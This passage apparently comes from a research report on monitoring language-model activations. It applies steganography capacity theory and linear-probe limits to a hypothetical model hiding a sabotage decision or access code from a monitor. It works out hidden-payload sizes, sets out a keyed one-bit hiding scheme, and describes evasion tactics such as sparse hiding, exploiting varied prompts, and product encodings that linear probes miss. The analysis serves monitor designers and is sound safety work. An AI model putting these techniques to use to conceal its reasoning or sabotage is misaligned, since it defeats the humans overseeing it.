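They also searched for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same activation in any model they tested. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, and the threshold for a match was one millionth.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, which real models don't use. An activation made of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 2^65,536 possible values. Possible texts outnumber those values once they are longer than about 3,860 tokens, so some texts must share an activation. Most of those texts are gibberish, and the limit matters little in practice. Coarser rounding matters more. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no shared activations after rounding each number to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

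Someone with the activations at every position can recover the exact prompt. The method of Nikolaou and colleagues tries candidates for the first token until the model produces the recorded activation, then moves on to the second token. It recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds each. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently from the last activation alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attributes the remaining difficulty to computation, since only one text can be the right answer.

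In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct a text from a model's last activation alone. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the decoders recovered 35% of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5% in 512-token texts. At that longer length, small transformers trained to predict the next token did barely better than untrained ones. A transformer trained to regenerate its input reached 43%, and a different type of network reached 92%, so vector size was not the main obstacle. Badger's explanation is that predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training does little to make a model keep the rest in an accessible form.

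Both results can be true because injectivity only requires the activations for different inputs to differ somewhere, whereas a decoder has to interpret the difference. Activations may therefore contain information that a decoder can't use.

In the running case, finding the access code in an activation is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, because an honest model that read the same prompt would also have some trace of the code in its activations. A monitor has to detect that the model is keeping the code ready for use, or is about to use it.

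### How much reaches the output

Much of the information a model takes in never affects its answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much of it reaches the logits, the model's final scores for the tokens in its vocabulary. They showed simple scenes of coloured objects to models that accept images and text, and asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was present. They then trained linear probes to recover other facts about the scene from the activations and the logits.

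| What the probe reads (Qwen3-VL-8B) | Colour of the object, % correct | Size of the object, % correct | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer's activation | 85 | 89 | 0.60 |
| Top 30–40 logits | 84 | 73 | 1.51 |
| Top 2 logits ("yes" and "no") | 14 | 56 | 1.78 |
| Guessing | 12 | 50 | 2.00 |

The activation contained a lot of information about every part of the scene. The two logits that mattered for the answer contained almost none of it, but a few dozen logits revealed the object's colour nearly as well as the full activation, and also revealed properties that the question had not mentioned. Most of these extra tokens are unlikely to be chosen, so information can reach the logits without changing the answer's wording. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that probes show what information is available but not whether the model uses it.

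An experiment by Bell suggests that it is risky to isolate the behaviour-relevant part of activations by finding the directions in which a small change most affects the next token. In Mistral-7B, the 128 most sensitive directions accounted for over 99% of the measured sensitivity. Yet deleting them from a middle layer changed the next-token probabilities very little, with a KL divergence of 0.06 nats, whereas deleting everything else produced a divergence of several nats. A monitor restricted to the most sensitive directions could therefore miss most of what the prediction depends on. Bell estimated the directions from only 200 examples, and they were not stable when he split the sample in half.

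### When one bit is enough

An activation's total capacity is a poor measure of danger, because a decision between two actions takes one bit, however elaborate the actions are. The knowledge of how to sabotage a program is already in the model's weights, and the activation only has to select it.

Computer security researchers reached the same conclusion about covert channels, which let a program leak information through a mechanism not meant for communication. Analysts used to rate these channels by their capacity, the number of bits per second they could carry reliably over a long period. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang argue that capacity alone is not enough to judge a system's vulnerability, and propose using a "small message criterion" alongside it. A channel that delivers one bit and then closes has a long-run capacity of zero, but that bit may be an order to attack. *Capacity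 Is the Wrong Paradigm* (2002), by Moskowitz, Chang and Newman, extends the argument to steganography.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* of covert channels divides systems by what it takes to compromise them. For some, a small, fixed amount of information is enough. Others are in danger only if information leaks continuously at a high rate. The threats from a language model divide in much the same way:

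| What the model hides | Bits needed | Compared with one activation's raw storage |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to sabotage the program | 1 | 1 part in 65,536 |
| Whether it believes it is being tested | 1 | 1 part in 65,536 |
| Which of 1,000 lines to sabotage | about 10 | 0.02% |
| A 32-bit access code | 32 | 0.05% |
| A 200-token plan in ordinary English | about 600 | 0.9% |
| A copy of its own weights (8 billion, at 16 bits each) | 128 billion | about 2 million activations |

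Shrinking the activations would not prevent any of the first five. Rounding every number to 4 bits would still leave 16,384 bits, and a model with an eighth as many numbers would have 8,192 bits at the usual precision. The spare room does help a model hide a single bit, because the model can choose among many ways to encode the bit and can repeat it. But repeating it also gives the warden more evidence to combine.

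A capacity limit helps against the last threat, weight theft, because a thief has to get the weights out of the operator's systems to use them. If the weights have to leave as text, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, so a full copy would take at least 7.5 billion tokens. An operator could prevent that by capping how much text the model outputs, without monitoring activations.

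## Work out what evidence pooled over many tokens can reveal

Evidence from a probe that barely beats guessing on one token can become nearly conclusive over ten thousand, because weak evidence adds up when it consistently favours the same answer. Under the square root law, if hiding data disturbs the cover's statistics, the payload that can escape detection grows only with the square root of the cover's size, so four times as many tokens can hide only twice as much. In the running case, under idealised assumptions, one layer can hide at most about 413 bits over 1,000 tokens if the best possible detector is to do only slightly better than guessing.

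### The square root law and its proof

Ker presents the law in a deliberately simple model. The cover is n independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability p. Alice uses each bit for her payload with probability m/n, so she uses m of them on average. A bit that she uses is 1 with a different probability, q. Willie may know all these numbers, but not which bits she used. Then:

- If m/√n grows without limit as n grows, some detector becomes arbitrarily accurate.
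- If m/√n shrinks to zero, every detector ends up no better than guessing.

Willie can prove the first statement by counting ones. Suppose q is larger than p. He expects np ones in an innocent cover and m(q − p) more if there is a payload, so he raises an alarm when the excess is more than half of that. By Hoeffding's inequality, a count of n independent bits exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2t²/n), and the same bound applies to falling short. Putting t = m(q − p)/2 gives

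false alarm rate and miss rate, each ≤ e^(−m²(q−p)²/(2n))

If m/√n grows without limit, so does m²/n, and both error rates fall to zero.

The second statement is about every detector, so its proof needs the KL divergence D. With a payload, each bit is 1 with probability p + ε, where ε = (m/n)(q − p). When ε is small, this changes the distribution of one bit by a divergence of about ε²/(2p(1 − p)). Divergences of independent bits add up, so for the whole cover

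D ≈ n · ε²/(2p(1 − p)) = (m²/n) · (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p))

If m/√n shrinks to zero, so does D. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the two error rates add up to nearly 1, which is no better than guessing.

The table uses p = 0.5 and q = 0.7. Its last column gives the lowest sum of error rates Willie can reach by counting ones.

| Cover bits (n) | Payload bits (m) | Extra ones | Standard deviation of the count | Sum of error rates |
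|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 0.84 |
| 4 million | 2,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 4 million | 4,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.84 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0.05 |

Alice is equally safe in the first, second and fourth rows, where her payload is the square root of the cover size. If she always hides one bit in every thousand, she is fairly safe in a million bits and almost certain to be caught in a hundred million. An ordinary communication channel, by contrast, can carry one bit per thousand symbols indefinitely. Ker therefore warns against describing hidden payloads by their "rate". For the same reason, readers can't judge how safe a payload is from a figure in bits per token unless they also know the length of the transcript.

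Bash and colleagues trace the square root to a general property of KL divergence: it grows with the square of a small disturbance. Halving the disturbance at each position divides that position's contribution to D by four, so Alice can use four times as many positions for the same total D. Each position then carries half as much, so the total payload doubles.

If m/√n approaches a fixed number, a case neither half of the law covers, that number determines how well the best detector can do. Ker calls it the root rate. In the example, a root rate of 1 gives a D of 0.08. In *Imperfect Stegosystems*, Filler (2011) proposes the root rate as the proper measure of capacity for any scheme that leaves traces.

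### Tests beyond independent bits

The elements of real covers depend on one another. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proves the law for covers that form a stationary Markov chain, where each element depends only on the one before it and the statistics stay the same throughout. The proof assumes that Alice's changes are independent of each other. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) mentions a later proof for Markov random fields, in which an element can depend on several neighbours. Neither proof applies to a transformer, because attention lets token 900 depend directly on token 50.

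Photographs don't satisfy the assumptions of these proofs either, but the payload they can hide still approximately follows the square root law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) reports tests of three hiding methods against four detectors, with a range of image sizes and payloads, and found "close accordance with a square root law". Filler plotted the largest payload that kept a detector's error rate fixed as the images grew. On logarithmic axes, the fitted slopes were 0.53 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 of an exact square root law and well below the 1 of a payload proportional to image size.

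Vlasov repeated the test with newer methods on 9,539 photographs from one camera and a separate set of 10,000 from seven cameras. The detector took 22,510 measurements of each image. The square root law still appeared to hold, although √N log N may describe modern hiding methods more precisely than √N, where N is the number of pixels. Bash and colleagues explain that such a logarithm can arise when Bob receives an exact copy of what Alice sends. A good code can then convey about log N bits with each change, because Alice's choice of which element to change also carries information.

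These experiments can't confirm the theorem, because nobody has a perfect hiding method or an optimal detector to test. They do support treating the law as a robust rule of thumb, as *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) does.

### How many bits fit in the running case

Activations vary continuously, so covert radio is a closer model for them than a string of bits. Alice adds a weak signal of power P to Gaussian noise of variance σ². Bash and colleagues show that Willie can limit her using only a meter that averages the power of n readings. Noise alone makes that average fluctuate by about σ²√(2/n), and Alice's signal raises it by P. To stay hidden, she must reduce P roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The information in each reading is proportional to P, so the total over n readings is proportional to n/√n, or √n.

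Wang and colleagues worked out the constant. If Alice has to keep D below a budget δ, the calculation for large n is:

D ≈ nP²/(4σ⁴), so the largest safe power is P = 2σ²√(δ/n)

information per reading = ½ ln(1 + P/σ²) ≈ √(δ/n)

payload ≈ n × √(δ/n) = √(nδ) nats

The noise level cancels out because louder noise hides a stronger signal, but Bob hears the same noise and needs a stronger signal to read the message. Wang and colleagues compare the two distributions in the opposite order from the formula in the background section, but Pinsker's inequality holds for either order.

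In the running case, n is 4,096 × 1,000 = 4,096,000. A budget of δ = 0.02 keeps the sum of the warden's error rates at 0.9 or more. The payload is then √(0.02 × 4,096,000), or about 286 nats (413 bits). The signal that carries it has a typical size of only 1.2% of a standard deviation in each number.

The 32-bit access code would fit about 13 times. The 600-bit plan from the previous section would need a transcript of about 2,100 tokens. The limit is 826 bits at 4,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens it is about 4,100 bits, or one bit for every 24 tokens.

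The one-bit decision to sabotage the program is far easier to hide. Suppose Alice and Bob share a secret list of random plus and minus signs, one for each of the 4,096,000 numbers. Alice moves every number by 0.0015 standard deviations, in the direction of its sign to send a 1 and in the opposite direction to send a 0. Bob multiplies each number by its sign and adds up the results, and he reads the bit wrong about once in 740 attempts. The approximation in Bash and colleagues' proof gives a D of about five millionths of a nat for a warden without the signs, so the warden's error rates add up to at least 0.998.

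### Why 413 bits is only a rough guide

The estimate depends most on the secret key. The model's weights act as the key, so the 413-bit limit holds only if the owner can't work out how the later layers read the payload.

If the variation in the 4,096 numbers is Gaussian, they don't have to be independent, because a change of coordinates turns correlated numbers into independent ones without affecting D or the payload. But some of the new coordinates may be unusable, either because they vary so little that rounding would erase a safe signal or because the later layers don't read them. If only 400 coordinates per token were usable, the limit for 1,000 tokens would drop to about 129 bits.

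Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, which could help either the model or the monitor. A model that writes values that normal activations never take would be easy to catch. But a layer reads the residual stream before adding to it, so it has access to part of the cover in advance, like someone hiding a message in a photograph. That access can increase the payload by a logarithmic factor. The base-2 logarithm of 4,096,000 is about 22, so the true limit could be several times higher than 413 bits.

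The formula also assumes a code that lets Bob recover a message, with almost no errors, from a signal far weaker than the noise. Wang and colleagues prove only that such codes exist. Nobody has shown that the later layers of a language model could do this kind of decoding.

### Adding up weak evidence

The same arithmetic tells a monitor's designers how much they gain from a longer transcript. Suppose a payload raises a probe's score by 0.05 standard deviations at every token. On a single token that is nearly useless, with an AUROC of about 0.51. Averaging n independent scores leaves the shift unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n, so the shift measured in standard deviations of the average is

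pooled shift = 0.05 × √n

The gap between the mean scores of guilty and innocent transcripts is 1.6 standard deviations over 1,000 tokens and 5 over 10,000. With a threshold that flags 1% of innocent transcripts, the monitor would catch about 23% of guilty transcripts at 1,000 tokens and 99.6% at 10,000.

A tiny divergence per token therefore doesn't guarantee that a hidden signal will go undetected. A shift of 0.05 gives a D of only 0.00125 nats per token, but 12.5 nats over 10,000 independent tokens. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin criticise one of Cachin's definitions because it counts a scheme as secure if D divided by the cover's length tends to zero, even though D itself can keep growing until the warden makes almost no errors.

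The calculation assumes that the probe reads the right direction. Without labelled examples, a warden might know only what innocent activations look like on average. It could average the activations over the transcript and measure how far the result lies from the innocent average, counting all 4,096 directions equally. Chance deviations in the other 4,095 directions would then hide most of the signal. For the same shift of 0.05 in one unknown direction, a pooled shift of 5 takes about 181,000 independent tokens, roughly 18 times the 10,000 needed when the direction is known.

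Averaging also works only if the payload is present at many tokens. A model might store its decision at token 50 and use attention to retrieve it at token 900. If that shifts the score by 3 standard deviations at one token, the average over 1,000 tokens moves by less than a tenth of the average's own standard deviation. Using the highest score instead doesn't help much, because the highest of 1,000 scores from tokens without the payload is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Detecting the decision would require a stronger signal at that token or a reason to check that token in particular.

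### When tokens are not independent

Neighbouring tokens belong to the same sentence, and attention copies information between them, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. A second token therefore adds less evidence than the first, by an amount that depends on the kind of correlation. The table shows this for the same shift of 0.05.

| Tokens in the transcript | Pooled shift if tokens are independent | If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9 | If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.01 |
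|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 15.8 | 3.6 | 0.50 |

In the third column, the correlation between two tokens is multiplied by 0.9 for each further token of distance between them. If r is the correlation between neighbours, n tokens count as about n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones, so here 19 tokens count as one. The monitor needs 19 times as much text as it would if the tokens were independent, but more text still helps.

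The last column shows a worse problem, though it looks milder. A transcript's topic or style might move all its scores up or down together. Even if this shared movement accounts for only 1% of the variance, n tokens count as n/(1 + 0.01(n − 1)) independent ones, which never exceeds 100. More text from the same transcript therefore cannot raise the pooled shift above 0.5.

One remedy is to compare different parts of the same transcript, because subtracting one part's average from another's cancels any offset they share. If a payload appears halfway through a 10,000-token transcript, the difference between the two halves' averages shifts by 2.5 standard deviations. The warden would have to guess roughly when the hiding starts, and a payload present from the first token would also cancel out.

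Another remedy is to use more transcripts. If their offsets are independent, 100 transcripts of 1,000 tokens give a pooled shift of 4.8, whereas a single transcript of 100,000 tokens gives 0.5. Designers can check whether offsets limit their monitor by averaging its scores within each of many innocent transcripts of different lengths. If the spread of those averages stops shrinking as the transcripts get longer, the √n formula will overstate what the monitor can do.

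### Pooling across transcripts

In 2007, Ker proved a version of the square root law for this situation, which he calls batch steganography. Alice divides a payload of m bits among N separate covers, and Willie examines each cover and combines the results. As Vlasov restates the theorem, a pooled detector becomes arbitrarily accurate if m/√N grows without limit. If m/√N shrinks to zero, Alice can defeat every pooled detector by spreading the payload equally.

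Away from these extremes, the best way to pool depends on how Alice spreads the payload. Among 100 transcripts with independent scores, shifting one score by 5 standard deviations makes that transcript stand out but moves the average by only half of the average's own standard deviation. If she instead shifts every score by 0.3 standard deviations, the average moves by 3 of its standard deviations, though no single transcript looks unusual. Ker describes this as a game in which neither side has one fixed strategy that is always best. In 2010 only a few special cases had solutions, and Ker listed good pooling strategies among the open problems.

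To keep the total D below a fixed limit, Alice must hide less in each cover as the number of covers grows. Wang and colleagues note that their codes can't be reused because each repetition makes detection more likely. A deployed language model is at a disadvantage here because its weights stay the same from one transcript to the next, and it has no information about how many transcripts the warden will collect. If each transcript contributes a D of 0.02, the total reaches 2 after 100 independent transcripts, and Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how well the warden can detect the hiding. To keep the total at 0.02 over 10,000 transcripts, the model could hide only about 4 bits in each instead of 413.

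The model is much harder to detect if it hides payloads less often. If it hides a payload in one transcript out of ten, chosen at random, the average divergence per transcript falls by a factor of about 100. The warden then needs around 10,000 transcripts to reach the same total of 2.

Pooled evidence may show that a model is hiding something without identifying which transcripts are affected. It could justify investigating or withdrawing the model, but it arrives too late to stop a particular act of sabotage. It also requires transcripts with nothing hidden for comparison, and these may not exist if the model has always hidden something.

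### Exact imitation of the cover

The square root law applies only if hiding changes the statistics of the cover. If Alice can reproduce them exactly, D is zero for a cover of any length n, and her payload can grow in proportion to n.

Wang and Moulin show how to hide a message undetectably when the cover is a sequence of independent symbols. Their code changes the order of the symbols but keeps the number of each kind. Alice and Bob also share a secret shuffle of the positions, chosen uniformly at random. In an innocent cover, every ordering of the same symbols is equally likely, and the secret shuffle makes this true of Alice's version too. Willie therefore can't distinguish her version from an innocent cover, and each symbol can carry a fixed amount of payload on average.

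A language model generates its own covers, so this case may seem to fit it naturally. Wang and Moulin point out that a sender with complete freedom over the cover only has to produce objects from the right distribution, but they add that this would be highly impractical for a large set of messages because real covers have complicated distributions. Filler, Ker and Fridrich think it unlikely that anyone will ever build a perfectly secure scheme for covers as complex as digital media.

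A language model has the same difficulty with its activations. Training against a monitor could make the two distributions more alike, but only in the respects that the monitor measures. Any remaining differences would still add up over many tokens for a warden who measured something new.

### Silence that looks like a message

Alice can also hide a payload proportional to n if innocent signals already look like a random mixture of messages. In an example from Wang and colleagues, she can send −1, +1 or nothing. When she sends nothing, the receiver's equipment outputs −1 or +1 with equal probability, so she can send −1s and +1s in equal proportions without changing the distribution of outputs Willie sees. If each symbol has a 10% chance of arriving wrong, she can send about 0.53 bits per symbol, the same as if she didn't need to hide.

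The counterpart in a model is slack, which is variation that doesn't change the meaning. A model might describe a file as "large" in half of its transcripts and "big" in the other half, with different activations for each. If a hidden decision determined the choice and each word still appeared half the time, the frequencies would not reveal it. Many such choices could together carry a payload that grows with the length of the text.

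But the proportions would have to match in every context, not just overall. If the model normally prefers "big" in informal conversations, a payload that ignored this preference would leave evidence. The choice of word would also have to be unrelated to anything else the warden can see, including the sabotage that follows it.

### Uncertainty about what is normal

So far we have assumed that the warden, Willie, knows the innocent distribution exactly. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, study what happens when he doesn't. Each channel flips bits with some probability, and Willie's is noisier than Bob's. If everyone knows these probabilities, Alice can hide a number of bits proportional to √n. If everyone knows only the ranges they lie in, she can hide a number proportional to n, because Willie can't tell her signal from slightly higher channel noise.

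The numbers in the running case change a lot if the variance of innocent activations differs from one transcript to the next. Suppose every value between 0.99 and 1.01 is equally likely, and Alice and Bob share a key. A signal that raises the variance by 0.001 moves this range by a twentieth of its width. Even if Willie could measure the variance perfectly, his error rates would add up to at least 0.95.

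| Tokens | Payload if the warden knows the normal variance | Payload if it varies by 1% either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 206 bits | about 2,950 bits |
| 4,000 | 413 bits | about 11,800 bits |

Both columns allow the warden the same small advantage over guessing. An uncertainty of 1% is enough for the payload to quadruple when the number of tokens quadruples.

Willie can sometimes remove his uncertainty about the noise by waiting. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work in which he listens over many periods and uses the quiet ones to estimate the noise, which restores the square root law. The paper then shows that a jammer on Alice's side can prevent this by changing the power of the background noise at random from one period to the next, so that what Willie learned in a quiet period is out of date by the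 time Alice transmits. The jammer doesn't have to know when she transmits, and she can send a number of bits proportional to n even against the best possible detector.

Users can unintentionally act as a jammer for a language model. A request for a poem and a request to repair a database may produce activations with different averages and variances, and the next request may resemble neither. Calibrating a monitor on past innocent transcripts therefore doesn't establish what is normal for new ones. Che and colleagues advise taking square root results "with a pinch of salt" because results in this field depend so heavily on which models one accepts as realistic.

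### A warden who can predict the background

Much of the variation between transcripts has visible causes, such as the topic of the prompt, and a warden who can predict their effects can subtract them. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, published in July, calculate how much this helps. Willie knows everything about the public part of the signal that he could physically find out. He subtracts his best estimate of it and looks for Alice's signal in the remainder. The payload in nats is then

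(σ₀²/σ_B²) × √(nδ)

Here σ₀² is the variance of Willie's remainder, including his estimation errors, and σ_B² is the variance of the noise that Bob still faces.

The limit of 413 bits drops to 41 if a warden can predict 90% of the variance in a model's activations and the later layers can't. It stays at 413 if both can, and rises to about 4,130 if the later layers can predict 90% and the warden can predict none. The payload therefore depends on how well the later layers predict ordinary activations compared with the warden, and the later layers may have an advantage because they use those activations.

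The warden's prediction must come from something that doesn't contain the payload. The model's owner can recompute every activation from the weights and the text, but the recomputed activations would contain the payload too, so subtracting them would remove the evidence. A trusted model's activations on the same text might serve as the prediction, if the designers can translate them into the monitored model's activations.

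Ahmadi and colleagues also consider a remainder whose variance changes over time. Alice does best by making her signal's power proportional to the square of that variance, so a position with three times the variance gets nine times the power. If a model learned to hide this way, most of the payload would be in the tokens that the warden predicts worst. Weighting every token equally would then be a poor choice, and so would ignoring the unpredictable tokens because they are noisy.

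The theorem assumes that the remainder is Gaussian with a known variance. If Willie remains unsure of that variance no matter how much he observes, the payload may again grow in proportion to n.

### Which case a model resembles

A model doesn't escape the square root law just because the same weights produce the cover and the payload. Exact imitation would require matching the cover in every respect that a warden might measure, and a random mixture would require choices that are unpredictable in context. Training could produce either the match or the unpredictable choices.

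Uncertainty about normal activations is harder to dismiss, because it requires no skill from the model. It depends on how varied the prompts are and how well the warden can predict their effects, so a monitor's designers have some influence over it. A coding agent that works on one company's programs should have fairly stable normal activations, and its owner can collect many similar transcripts. The square root law is a reasonable guide in that case, if some of those transcripts contain no hidden payload. For a general-purpose chatbot whose users may ask about anything, the designers should assume that a hidden payload could grow in proportion to the length of the transcript until their own measurements show otherwise.

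## Find what a linear monitor cannot see

The square root law limits even the best possible detector. A linear probe is much weaker and can miss payloads that a slightly more complex detector would easily find. It gets no information about a label if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of that label. Trained models seem to store most of what monitors look for in a form that linear probes can detect, but the transformer architecture doesn't require this.

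### One probe reads one direction

A linear probe's score, w·h + b, doesn't change when the activation h moves perpendicular to w. With the weights from the background example, (0.6, 0.2, −1), adding (1, 2, 1) to any activation changes the score by 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0. An activation of 4,096 numbers can move any distance in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

Each extra probe covers at most one more direction. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) built a bank of eight probes for toxicity, sentiment and six kinds of harmful content. The bank had no probe for privacy violations, and only 1.4% of the privacy direction lay within the directions it covered. When they transferred a privacy probe to a second model using only those directions, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.95 using all directions. It still did better than chance because privacy violations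 are correlated with things the bank covers.

Training a new probe on labelled examples of the payload can fix this. The harder case is a payload that no linear probe can be trained to decode.

### When every linear probe fails

Suppose each transcript has a label, such as "will sabotage" or "won't". Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that these statements are equivalent:

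- For any convex loss, no linear probe has a lower average loss than the best probe that ignores the activation.
- The average activation is the same for every value of the label.
- Every number in the activation has zero covariance with the label.

A loss is convex if its curve, plotted against the score, never bends downwards. The loss that logistic regression uses is convex.

If the average activation is the same for every label, a probe with a convex loss does no better than one that gives every transcript the same score regardless of its activation. To show this, we can replace each activation with the average for its label. The score is a weighted sum, so each transcript's new score is the average score for its label. By Jensen's inequality, this replacement cannot increase the average loss. But because the averages are equal, every transcript now gets the same score.

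For the other direction, let p be the share of guilty transcripts, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of guilty and innocent transcripts. Start with the best probe that ignores the activation, so w = 0. For a small change in w, the loss of logistic regression changes by about

p(1 − p) · (μ₀ − μ₁)·w

If the averages differ, moving w slightly towards μ₁ − μ₀ makes this negative. The probe then beats one that ignores the activation.

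The covariance condition expresses the same difference. If the label is 1 for guilty and 0 for innocent, and p is the fraction of transcripts that are guilty, the covariance of each number with the label is p(1 − p) times the gap between its two averages. For example, if half the transcripts are guilty and a number averages 0.3 in those and 0.1 in the others, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. Designers can check each number separately, because the covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances. If all 4,096 covariances are zero, every linear score has zero covariance with the label.

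The theorem concerns average losses, but a monitor uses a threshold, which can separate transcripts even when a linear score cannot reduce the average loss. Suppose a number is always 0 in innocent transcripts, while in guilty ones it is −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gives this number no weight. Yet a monitor that flagged every value below −0.5 would catch 90% of guilty transcripts with no false alarms. That monitor is linear, but the usual training would not find it. The Cramér–Wold theorem implies that any payload that changes the distribution of the activations also changes the distribution of at least one linear score. Designers should therefore compare the spread of scores as well as their averages.

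### A bit hidden in a product

In this example, two numbers in the activation are each 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The model sabotages the program when their signs match.

| Decision | First number | Second number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sabotage | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| No sabotage | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| No sabotage | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both numbers average 0 whether or not the model plans sabotage, so logistic regression learns weights of zero. No other weights would rank the cases better, because the scores are symmetric around the bias b both when the model plans sabotage and when it doesn't, which makes the AUROC exactly 0.5. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of numbers, gets every case right.

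Lee and Kondor ran this test after mixing the two numbers into an activation of 64 numbers. Linear probes were 50.1% accurate, and quadratic probes were 100% accurate.

A later layer could read the bit easily. In the simplest kind of MLP, each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. One neuron could add the two numbers while another adds their negatives. Their outputs would add up to 2 for sabotage and 0 for no sabotage. If the MLP writes that total to the residual stream, a linear probe can read the decision there, so a bit that linear probes cannot detect at layer 20 may be easy to detect at layer 21.

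Averaging over tokens can hide the bit from a quadratic probe too. If the signs vary at random from token to token, the average of each number over 1,000 tokens is typically about 0.03 in size. The product of the two averages is then about 0.001 in size instead of 1, so almost any noise would obscure it. The probe therefore has to multiply the two numbers at each token before averaging.

### What later linear layers can recover

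In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied what happens after a label is hidden from linear probes. They call activations log-linearly guarded when logistic regression, or its version for several labels, can extract almost no usable information about the label. Earlier researchers had argued that a later linear layer couldn't recover the label either. Ravfogel et al. proved a version of this claim for classifiers that choose between two options, but showed that it can fail for classifiers with more than two.

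In the product example, a later layer can take the two numbers, x and y, compute four scores (x + y, y − x, −x − y and x − y), and choose the option with the highest. For the activation (1, 1), the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the first option wins. Each row of the table above produces a different winner, so the winner reveals whether the model plans sabotage. Choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, although each score is linear.

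They also tested this on activations from BERT, an older language model, for short biographies labelled by gender. They first removed gender from the activations until linear classifiers did almost no better than guessing. Classifiers with four to eight options could still recover gender almost perfectly, but the researchers had trained them to leak it. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked much less.

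A Llama 3 model chooses its next token from about 128,000 options, so its choice could depend on a bit that no linear probe could learn from its last activation. For instance, each row of the table could lead to a different token, and two of the four tokens could start a sabotaged line.

### How linear trained models are

Nobody has shown that models store decisions this way without being made to. The linear representation hypothesis, which is the more common expectation, holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features have directions, from a weak one, in which some do. It argues that the hypothesis can be tested only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

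Their survey describes an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a piece was black or white, but reached 99% at telling whether it belonged to the player about to move. A piece's colour depends on whose piece it is and which colour is about to move, and these combine in the same way as the two signs in the product example. A designer who probed only for colour might have concluded that the model did not clearly represent the board.

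Many results like the second support the hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the features that linear probes have repeatedly found, and notes that changing activations along these directions also changes behaviour. One likely reason is that networks contain many linear transformations, which can use such features with little distortion.

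Belrose and colleagues tested whether models depend on this kind of information. They edited the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B to remove everything a linear probe could learn about parts of speech. The model's loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

More recent comparisons also favour linear probes. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained on one kind of grammatical error often worked on others, though less accurately. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested models that take audio as input and found that small neural networks recovered little more information about how something was said than linear probes did.

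In *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025), the best nonlinear probe for harmful prompts beat the linear one by 0.04 to 1.5 points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and detection rate. The gain reached 10% for some categories of harm in some models. All these probes read an average over tokens, so the experiment could easily have missed products whose signs vary from token to token.

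### Known exceptions

*Understanding Unreliability* calls the strong version of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" for language models. The best-known exceptions are the circles in which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as adding two months to a date.

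A linear probe can still pick out a single month, because a weighted sum can be highest at any chosen point on the circle. But if the 12 months are evenly spaced, the six odd-numbered months and the six even-numbered months both average to the centre of the circle, so a linear probe that reads only the circle learns nothing about whether a month is odd or even.

A quadratic probe would fail too. Lee and Kondor tested alternating labels around a circle and found that a probe needs products of N numbers to separate 2N points, so it would need products of six for the 12 months. But in a real model, a probe might also be able to read the label from other directions.

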